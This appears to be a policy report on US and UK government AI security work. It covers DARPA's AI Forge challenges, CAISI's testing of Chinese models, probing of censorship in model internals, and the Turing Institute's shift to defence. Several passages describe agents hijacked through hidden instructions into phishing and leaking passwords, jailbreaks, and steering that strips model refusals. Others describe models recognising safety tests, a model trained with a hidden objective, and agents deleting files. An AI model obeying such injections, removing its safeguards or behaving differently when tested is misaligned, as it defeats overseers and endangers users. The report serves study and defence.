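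This resembles the memo's first recommendation, and the Federation of American Scientists made the connection itself. The memo's influence is hard to judge because the plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). On the same day, the White House issued a rule telling agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, but the rule had nothing to do with interpretability.

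In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the research item and called the opacity of AI a serious national security risk. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was giving NSF sweeping new tasks, including investment in interpretable AI, while "gutting" the agency. AI Forge is partly protected from this problem because DARPA leads it, but its teams will come from universities, and NSF is a major funder of the graduate students and basic research they depend on.

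DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 to choose the research problems. It brought together eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. The 2021 directive on intelligence priorities contains no step for turning an agency's need into a research programme, but the workshop's attendees did this directly. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), describes the outcome as a consensus on 15 challenges.

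Buyers, sellers and funders reached the consensus. In its accounts of the workshop, DARPA doesn't mention any university researchers, although they will have to solve the problems. It hasn't named the companies either, so outsiders can't compare the list of challenges with what each company sells.

### Five interpretability challenges

DARPA set out the 15 challenges in *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants that it released in June and plans to revise every six months. Five concern interpretability. DARPA wants to move beyond explanations "in routine settings" to what it calls operational interpretability, which means methods that suit a particular user's role, work at scale, and perform well on tests relevant to a mission.

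DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature mattered. It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. Suppose a model searches satellite pictures for missile launchers, and researchers find a group of units, apparently a launcher detector, that is active in 90 of its 100 alarms. When they switch the units off and run those 90 pictures again, the model still raises the alarm in 72 of them, so only 18 of the alarms depended on those units. An operator would also like to know beforehand what the units will do in fog or when faced with an inflatable decoy. The researchers could show that they understood the mechanism by writing down their predictions before running those tests.

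An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, may fail because of something that happened hundreds of steps earlier. DARPA wants methods for finding the cause without access to the model's internals. For example, a supply agent might order the wrong parts at step 400 because it misread a unit of measurement at step 12. If investigators have a full record, they can restart the agent from the halfway point and see whether it still fails. If it does, the cause lies in the first half, and they can halve the range again. Nine restarting points are enough to narrow 400 steps down to one. Because agents don't behave identically every time, investigators might run each restart 20 times, for a total of 180 runs. This works only if a single step made the failure likely. DARPA also wants to explain gradual drift, where no such step exists.

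**Automatic explanations.** Specialists can't study every model by hand, so DARPA wants software that explains models to different kinds of user and handles text, images, sound and other sensor data. DARPA recognises that this software could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and therefore requires continuous checks. User ratings like those in the Explainable AI programme would not reliably catch unfaithful explanations. Testing every explanation causally would be better but slow, and if another AI model did the checking, somebody would have to check that model too.

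Research on agents as whole systems examines an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools to explain why it took a particular series of actions. When a monitor detects a problem, the interpretability tools should produce hypotheses that people can test. For example, if an agent deletes files that it was told to keep, one hypothesis is that its training rewarded tidy folders. Researchers could train a version without that reward and see whether the deletions stop. DARPA also suggests compiling behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures.

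**AI scientists.** DARPA asks how to judge the work of AI systems that know more than the experts who would normally review it. This is easiest when a result can be checked mechanically, as with Claude's proofs about software libraries, and much harder for a hypothesis about a new material, which may take years to confirm. The challenge is important, but it fits oddly under interpretability because a scientist can verify a result without knowing how the AI found it. DARPA later moved it elsewhere.

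Academic researchers can publish a good paper by explaining one behaviour in one model. Operational interpretability must also help a user make a decision, probably quickly, in conditions that may differ from those the researchers studied. It also requires evidence that the explanation is true. These requirements clearly improve on the weapons directive, which asks only for technology "explainable by relevant personnel".

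Even so, DARPA's guide contains no numerical targets for any of the five challenges. IARPA set them for LocUS, whereas an AI Forge team has to decide for itself how many failures an operator should be able to predict, and how far in advance. This is reasonable for basic research on problems nobody yet knows how to measure. But if each team chooses its own measure, DARPA may be unable to tell whose explanations work best, as happened in the Explainable AI programme.

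### Control and adversarial robustness

The control challenges concern how to keep an AI system doing what its operators intend, even when nobody fully understands it. DARPA wants models that recognise their own uncertainty and stop to ask for help, and a record of every component in a system, including those that other AI agents wrote. It also wants ways to correct an agent while it is running, and tests that predict how it will perform in real use. Another challenge concerns "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an agent can do. It involves the same problem Bell and LaPadula worked on, keeping secrets out of less classified files. DARPA wants sandboxes that are provably secure, but concedes that checking every action could make the agent too slow, so it suggests requiring advance approval only for the riskiest ones.

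Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working while someone is deliberately attacking it. The first challenge continues TrojAI's work on poisoned training data, but it is based on the assumption that developers will never find all of it, so the aim is to limit the damage. Other challenges concern attackers that are AI systems, groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, and better measures of robustness. DARPA takes the debatable position that the military benefits of models that keep learning while in use outweigh the risks, so researchers must make them secure. Such models would make the interpretability challenges harder, because a correct explanation of a model may become wrong after the model learns from the enemy's data.

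### Selection, money and access

Universities, including military academies, first join the AI Forge forum. Riverside Research, a non-profit, then posts a call for proposals, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website. Universities reply with five-page abstracts, and the programme's governing council invites some teams to a Pitch Day. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each. Each winning team has 12 months to produce results and demonstrate them to the council.

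In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) announced projects costing between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher", with several awards a year. The first cycle had a limit of $1.5 million per project, which had to cover salaries, tuition, travel and the university's overheads, though not computing. By comparison, the Pentagon's AI office had already awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each, according to Defense Daily's *DoD AI Office Awards Frontier AI Contracts For Workflow Needs*. One of those ceilings would pay for 133 AI Forge projects at the first-cycle limit. (A ceiling is the most that the office may spend, and the actual figure can be far lower.)

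Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. This keeps the reviewing manageable and stops a few famous departments from submitting a large share of the abstracts. It also means that a university with several good ideas has to choose one before reviewers see any of them. Its researchers can still join other universities' teams.

The rules exclude national laboratories and research centres that are government-funded or have long-term ties to the defence department. This keeps out several organisations with relevant experience, including the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which both studied trojans for IARPA. An independent interpretability group can take part only as a university's partner or subcontractor.

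A project's leader and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. DARPA originally expected to apply this limit to all key researchers, but someone with a temporary work visa may now serve as a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including a permanent resident, must submit a separate justification, fill in a government form and upload two identity documents. DARPA must approve foreign participants before they take part in the pitch.

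These rules are hard to reconcile with the programme's status as fundamental research, which Directive 189 protects. DARPA has elsewhere promised that its awards for such research carry no citizenship rules. The University of California refuses projects that exclude people by nationality, yet several of its campuses, including Berkeley, have joined the forum. They may reason that foreign researchers can still work on the projects. But a professor on a temporary visa can't lead one.

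The publication terms are much more open. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the software. DARPA told universities that couldn't accept shared intellectual property not to respond. It also asked whether universities could handle controlled or classified information. The projects themselves must qualify as fundamental research, so DARPA may be considering more restricted work later.

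According to *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), a set of slides by the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, the AI companies provide computing power and credits for using their models. In return, they get early software releases, intellectual property, contact with possible recruits, and DARPA's help with security clearances for their facilities. The companies have their own advisory board, and a second board represents national security agencies.

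Credits may not be enough for some of the research. They normally let a customer send prompts to a model and read its answers, which is adequate for studying failures from the outside, but switching off internal units requires access to the model's parameters. In the first cycle, teams reach the companies' models through the cloud and don't run them themselves. Unless a company offers deeper access, a team working on causal interpretability will have to use an open-weight model and hope that its findings also apply to the models the agencies use.

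DARPA received nearly 130 responses in the three weeks it allowed, and the forum's website later listed 129 participating institutions. The first cycle has closed, but the website listed no winners, active projects or published results.

### Nine challenges in place of fifteen

DARPA had promised to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list is very different from the first. It has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth subject, assurance. The table paraphrases the first list and the one in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

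| Subject | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal explanations; long-term failures; automatic explanations; agents; AI scientists | Predict emerging failures; establish what caused a failure |
| Control | Steerable models; records of components; sandboxes; correction during use; predictive tests | Keep agents within authorised limits; check steerability as goals change; control AI that does research by itself |
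| Robustness | Poisoned data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Keep a mission going despite adaptive attackers; keep AI secure and available after a compromise |
| Assurance | – | Verify scientific results beyond human expertise; maintain evidence that a system suits its mission |

The number of interpretability challenges fell from five to two, both about failure. The guiding question is now whether operators can detect a failure early enough to act, find its cause and correct it. Much of the original list could still fit under this question. For example, a team could study an agent's plans to predict its failures. The challenge on AI scientists has moved to assurance, where it makes more sense.

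Automatic explanations for different users no longer have their own challenge, and neither does the general study of how a model reaches its decisions. Researchers who propose to study a model that works correctly must now promise that the results will help with models that don't. This matters because researchers often learn about failures by studying normal behaviour first. Charles River Analytics did not discover that its Amidar agent had memorised its moves until it tried to explain why the agent played well. Seismologists likewise had to understand ordinary earthquakes before they could pick out explosions.

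The revision also shows how short the programme's horizon is. Two more lists could appear before a 12-month project ends, so the council's priorities may have changed by the time a team seeks to continue its work. Frequent revision makes sense in a field where models change within months, but it favours researchers who can adapt an existing method over those who need several years to develop a new one.

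The new subject of assurance is relevant to an objection that some researchers raised more than a year before the programme began. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones and so making it easier for the military to adopt AI that is not safe enough. The paper argues that defence systems must comply with established assurance frameworks.

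This criticism does not clearly apply to DARPA's guide, in which the agency asks for evidence certification officials can audit and treats interpretability as only one part of the case for using a system. It would apply if an agency accepted good explanations instead of requiring a system to meet a set failure rate. DARPA has left that possibility open because it has not defined how good an explanation must be or how much conventional testing it may replace.

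### Do AI companies neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that the challenges it addresses have no immediate commercial payoff, which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". Marge likewise says that "the market will not solve this organically."

This is at best half true for interpretability. The memo that made the case for public money cites research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and describes the companies as reaching new milestones. In a 2025 study cited in the memo, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first represented Texas internally, then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced this representation with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". DARPA wants to extend this kind of causal test, although its guide credits only "promising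 academic research" with laying the foundations.

The companies also have commercial reasons to work on several of the other problems, since customers will stop paying for an agent that deletes their files or obeys a stranger's instructions. The eight companies that helped DARPA identify neglected problems had an interest in which problems were selected, because public money would fund research they could use.

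DARPA's argument is much stronger where the government's situation differs from a developer's. Few commercial customers need an agent that can move between secret and unclassified files. A developer can also look inside its own model when something goes wrong, while an agency that rents the model usually can't, so the developer has less need of methods that work from the outside.

Another study cited in the memo shows how much this can matter. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. One experiment with four teams can't establish a general rule. Still, the challenge on long-term failures addresses the fourth team's situation, which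 companies have little reason to make a priority.

There is also a case for public research on problems that companies do study. An agency shouldn't have to rely on the seller's explanation of why a model is safe, just as the NSA's evaluators didn't rely on a computer maker's word in the 1980s. Since the Department of War excluded Anthropic from its systems, it has had less access to one of the leading groups in this field, which makes outside expertise more valuable.

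However, AI Forge's structure weakens its claim to independence. The companies supply the models and advise the programme, and DARPA invites them to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Their knowledge is useful, and university teams could hardly study the best models without their cooperation. But the published procedure ends with a demonstration to the governing council and doesn't mention a separate test team like the one NIST provided for TrojAI. CAISI already evaluates companies' models and would be an obvious candidate to do this testing.

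## Understanding rival states' AI models

American agencies study Chinese AI models to learn what China could do with them and whether Americans can use them safely. Much of this work requires no spying, because China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, has evaluated a series of them since 2025. It found that they were several months behind the best American models and that the early ones were far easier to hijack. Results on the models' political slant depend heavily on the language and wording of the questions.

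Chinese models are also widely used abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models that other developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen series. An American company can therefore inherit a flaw from a Chinese model without choosing a Chinese supplier.

### What testers can learn without spies

An agency that has downloaded a model can give it tasks, attack it and examine its internal activity for as long as the agency likes. The agency still won't learn who else uses the model or what the developer has withheld.

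| Question | Running the model | Examining its internals | Secret collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is it? | Gives scores on chosen tasks | Might reveal abilities it doesn't display | Needed for unreleased models |
| Can an attacker subvert it? | Shows which known attacks work | Might explain why they work | Needed to learn which flaws a rival exploits |
| Is it politically slanted? | Shows slant on the questions asked | Can help show whether it holds facts it withholds | Needed to learn who ordered the slant |
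| Does it contain a trojan? | Finds one only if a tester hits on the trigger | Offers a better chance, but no guarantee | Might reveal the trigger |
| Does an army use it? | Shows only what it could do for an army | Adds little | Needed |

Military use is the clearest case for secret collection. *Red Lines*, a 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security, judged that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and delays have limited their deployment. This account of the study comes from Huxiu's critical Chinese summary, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Anyone with enough computers can check what the models can do, but checking what has limited their deployment requires knowing what is happening inside Chinese headquarters.

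Running a model is also becoming less informative, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went within months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. The finding came from Neo Research, which also tested Kimi K2.6 (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

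### CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek

The 2024 memorandum on AI required the NSA to develop classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks. The 2025 Action Plan requires CAISI to research advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess how widely people adopt foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether rivals' systems bring security flaws or "malign foreign influence".

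CAISI therefore has to assess which country leads in AI as well as inspect products, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. When CAISI published its first evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

For this evaluation, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the gap was largest. The security results were much worse for DeepSeek:

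- **Hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey. In simulations they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
- **Jailbreaking.** A user words a request so as to get around a model's safeguards. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

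CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. This test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored AI models, so has a stake in the reputation of open ones, but some of the objections are good. CAISI looked for bias towards China but not towards the United States, and outsiders can't reproduce its private benchmarks. Hartford also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to servers in China, and a downloaded model, which an agency can run without an internet connection.

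Hartford is wrong that CAISI tested no other open models, since one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. But Hartford's question about whether weak safeguards are a DeepSeek problem or common to open models is still fair, because NIST's summary reports the American security results as a group and doesn't show how gpt-oss did. Hartford is right that CAISI reported no backdoors, but that is weak reassurance, since TrojAI's researchers needed specialised detectors to find trojans and still missed some.

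The choice of baseline mattered most for cost. CAISI reported that one American model did similar work for 35 per cent less than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, which is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5, the model that set the standard for performance. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they involve different American models, so a buyer can't get GPT-5's performance at the lower price.

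### Eight months behind, or two?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 was more careful about these choices. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and explained how it chose the American model for the cost comparison. It excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that developers bill for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

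To compare overall capability, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A student whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of answering it correctly. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14 (10 to the power 1.15), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has an even chance.

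CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only two months old.

Both can be right about the tests they used. On five science and mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5, but most of the tested models scored above 90 per cent on four of these, which leaves little room to tell them apart. DeepSeek V4 fell more than 30 points behind on three other benchmarks, which test rewriting programs in another language (PortBench), abstract reasoning, and solving hacking puzzles. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, and most of the reasoning tasks are private too.

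DeepSeek may have trained its model on public tests or similar material, which would raise its scores without making it equally good at new work. This is the best argument for the secret benchmarks that Hartford dislikes. But the private tests also cover different skills from the public mathematics contests, so the gap could partly reflect which skills DeepSeek chose to prioritise. CAISI could distinguish between these explanations by writing new, private mathematics problems that are as hard as the public ones.

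Small choices in testing can change a model's score. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used a prompt recommended by the developer for the mathematics benchmarks, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. They judged GLM-5.2, which came out in June, similar overall to an American model from the previous December, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it matched an American model from February, a lag of about four months.

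### Hijacking GLM-5.2 and testing Kimi K3's hacking

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and warned that tests through the developer's service might give different results. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks. In the real test it used the attack of each type that had worked best in practice runs, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software to generate new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

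The weakness CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models nine months earlier was therefore not a fixed feature of Chinese AI. An agency that had banned Chinese models because of the 2025 hijacking figures would need a better reason to keep the ban in July 2026.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's requests when they stated a malicious purpose, but never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

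In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

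That one success is the most important result for a network's defenders, because a criminal can run a model repeatedly. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, since it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

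The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This is the right way to estimate what a government with access to such a version could do, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on.

### Measuring political slant

Chinese law gives developers a reason to censor their models. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration that the country's internet regulator requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the questions and the Western models at most 3 per cent. The differences shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that they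 were caused by censorship and not just by weaker technology.

CAISI uses a different measure, the share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answer agrees with. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26 per cent in Chinese but 7 per cent in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. An analyst who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the slant. That slant would matter to an agency that used the model to summarise Chinese newspapers.

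The most detailed recent comparison is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from the testing company Vals AI, which tested Chinese, American and other models with hundreds of questions in five languages. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Some Chinese models criticised the Chinese government quite freely. The slant was generally smaller when models were told that a US company was using them, and when Chinese models were run as coding agents. Requiring yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially and made models more likely to remark that they were being tested.

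American models may pick up some of their slant from their training text. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that traced Chinese media in a public collection of such text, and notes that there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found censorship bias in every model it examined. This partly answers Hartford's complaint about one-sided testing, since the same questions reveal slant in American products. It also weakens the idea that buying American models solves the problem.

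Small samples can produce alarming results too. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared how often models censored questions about China and matching questions about the West, such as the killings at Tiananmen Square and at Kent State University. With eight pairs of questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the questions about China 88 percentage points more often. With 32 pairs, the difference was 9 points. Four of the 38 models that gave usable results had a difference above 20 points, including one American model, Amazon's Nova.

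CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had no section on political slant, although foreign influence is one of CAISI's assigned subjects.

### Looking for censorship inside a model

A model that gives a false account of Tiananmen may lack accurate information about what happened, or it may contain that information but not output it. An agency that wants to reuse the model has to determine which is the case, because training can more easily get a model to output information it already contains than add information it lacks.

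Frank examined nine small open-weight models from five developers. Simple probes perfectly separated politically sensitive questions from neutral ones in all nine. They did just as well when Frank shuffled the labels at random, because there were only 48 questions and thousands of internal measurements for each, enough to fit any labelling. When Frank trained the probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth, they were right at least 94 per cent of the time in every model tested this way, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. So the models represent political sensitivity, but this alone doesn't make them censor anything.

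To find out what the signal does, Frank interfered with it. If h is the model's internal activity and v is the direction of length 1 that separates sensitive questions from neutral ones, the altered activity is

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Suppose h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), so h · v is 3. With α = 1, the result is (0, 4), which has no political signal. With α = 8, the result is (−21, 4), which pushes the model hard in the opposite direction.

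Frank used values from 2 to 20 on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. At 8 the model stopped refusing, but most of its answers were wrong. Of the altered answers that human reviewers read, 39 per cent named the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1 per cent were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's knowledge of the event is stored together with its censorship of it. The errors could also have occurred because such strong interference disrupted the model, though similar treatment of the direction for refusing harmful requests never made it name a wrong event.

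Three other models did not invent events. Frank takes this as proof that removing the signal lets a model tell the truth, but accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, which is too small a change to be strong evidence.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) provides better evidence that models contain accurate information that they leave out of their answers. Qwen3 models often made false statements about Tiananmen or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but occasionally answered correctly. They gave correct answers more often when researchers removed the usual chat formatting, showed them sample answers, or trained them further on general examples of honesty. When asked to judge their own answers, the censored models spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. An agency could use some of these methods without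 understanding the model's internals.

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found a different kind of censorship in small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. These models normally reason at length before answering, but they skipped the reasoning on sensitive topics. The researchers found an internal direction associated with this "thought suppression", and subtracting it brought the reasoning back.

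They used a similar method on ordinary refusals, and it worked on American models too. The chance that Meta's Llama 3.1 would refuse a harmful request fell from 92 to 11 per cent, and Qwen2.5's fell from 91 to 6 per cent. Adding the direction instead of subtracting it made Qwen2.5 refuse nearly every harmless request. *Refusal Steering* (2025) both removed and introduced political refusals in a larger Qwen model. Research that exposes Chinese censorship therefore also shows how to strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model or add censorship to it.

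Refusals may be becoming less common. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of Frank's 16 questions in Chinese, while two newer Qwen models refused none and gave answers that an AI judge rated as pure propaganda. The judge was not very reliable on fine distinctions, but an evaluator who counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement. CAISI's measure avoids this mistake because it counts talking points.

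### The NSA and secret testing

In August 2026 a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported that the agency had taken a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme, and that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The NSA can test open-weight Chinese models without anyone's permission, so the request matters mainly for closed models, and most of the best closed models are American. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

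Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer can train its next model on a published test, and a detailed account of how Kimi K3 broke into a network would help criminals. But a flaw in a Chinese model is useful to the NSA for both attack and defence. Suppose the agency finds a sentence that makes any agent built on Qwen hand over its files. It could use the sentence against Chinese offices or warn the American companies whose products derive from Qwen, but it couldn't do both for long. IBM and the NSA faced a similar choice over differential cryptanalysis, and they kept the technique secret.

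The official tasks also favour tests of how models behave over studies of how they work internally. CAISI has built private tests for programming, hijacking and dangerous requests. NIST is adding a "sequestered testbed environment", which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). These tests produce scores that a minister or a general can compare. CAISI's published findings on Chinese models all concern their behaviour. Other researchers, including a university team and a scientist at a small company, studied how censorship works inside the models.

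Pressure for speed would widen this gap. *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 22 days after the model's release, and its Kimi K3 assessment, which covered only hacking, took a week. In three days, testers could run existing benchmarks but could hardly begin to explain a new model's behaviour. Frank found that a direction taken from Qwen3-8B had no clear effect on a model from Z.ai, so researchers may have to repeat this kind of work for each model.

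### Chinese testing of Chinese models

The Chinese government also tests AI models, but the results it publishes mainly cover Chinese ones. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), many of them for the safety of the code they write. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). CAICT did not name most of the models in its published results. For its 2026 round, companies register to take part and receive certificates.

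In July 2026 Chinese authorities, including the industry ministry, began building a safety benchmark that covers data leaks and invented facts (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, though the companies may have run private tests (China Economic Review, 2026, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*).

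"Safety" also means something different in these tests. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk". Chinese content rules cover some political subjects, so Chinese testers could fault an honest paragraph about Tiananmen that CAISI might count as a good result.

Chinese intelligence agencies presumably study American models as well, but they don't publish what they find. Their job is harder in one respect, because the best American models are closed and a Chinese tester can normally only send them prompts or try to steal them. American agencies can download many of China's best models and examine their internals.

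## The Alan Turing Institute and Britain's turn towards defence AI

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for AI and data science, a charity that gets about three-quarters of its income from the government. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked it to make defence and national security its priority, and made further investment depend on its doing so. Kyle tried to redirect a civilian institute that already had more than 400 employees and projects on heart disease and weather forecasting, whereas DARPA and IARPA usually start a new programme when they want new research.

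The British government funds research on interpretability and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) through a separate body, the AI Security Institute. Kyle had changed the institute's name and remit five months earlier.

### Defence contracts before 2025

David Cameron's government founded the Turing Institute in 2015 to study data science, and the institute expanded into AI two years later. Its members are five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder.

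The Alan Turing Institute already worked for the security agencies. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists among its strategic partners GCHQ (which intercepts communications, much as the NSA does), MI5 (the domestic security service), the Ministry of Defence and Dstl (the ministry's research laboratory). One project, Smoke and Mirrors, imitates the computer systems that run power grids and water stations. Malware inside the imitation behaves as if it had reached a real target, and the tool reports what the malware tried to do.

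Government money reaches the institute as grants and as contracts. A grant generally leaves the institute more say over what it studies, while a contract pays for work that a department or agency wants done. These figures, in millions of pounds, come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*:

| Year to March | Government grants | Government contracts |
|---|---|---|
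| 2021 | 18.95 | 2.86 |
| 2022 | 34.97 | 2.67 |
| 2023 | 32.13 | 5.63 |
| 2024 | 21.87 | 9.02 |
| 2025 | 24.16 | 12.94 |

The institute's grants brought in 13 times as much as its contracts in the year to March 2022, but less than twice as much in the year to March 2025. Some of the contracts may have been civilian, but the subsidiary that receives the institute's defence and security income earned £14.4 million that year, about 29 per cent of the institute's total income. So the institute was probably moving towards defence well before a minister told it to.

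### Kyle's letter of July 2025

In a letter to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, Kyle called for the institute to "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. A sovereign capability is technology that a country can use without another country's permission. Kyle wrote that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented" to support this focus, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) reports that he also wanted a leadership team that reflected the new priorities.

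The government gave military and financial reasons. Britain had just promised its NATO allies to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, and a government review had called for an immediate shift towards autonomy and AI in the armed forces. The government also said taxpayers weren't getting enough for their money. The Stack reports that Kyle accepted the institute's independence but thought it had to focus on "delivering value for money for citizens". The financial reason would justify reform, but it doesn't explain why the institute should work on defence rather than, say, health.

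The turn towards defence might also have let the government count the institute's funding towards its 5 per cent target, up to 1.5 points of which can go on security in a broad sense. When the BBC asked whether the funding would now count, Downing Street said only that this portion would include investments in the "overall resilience of our society".

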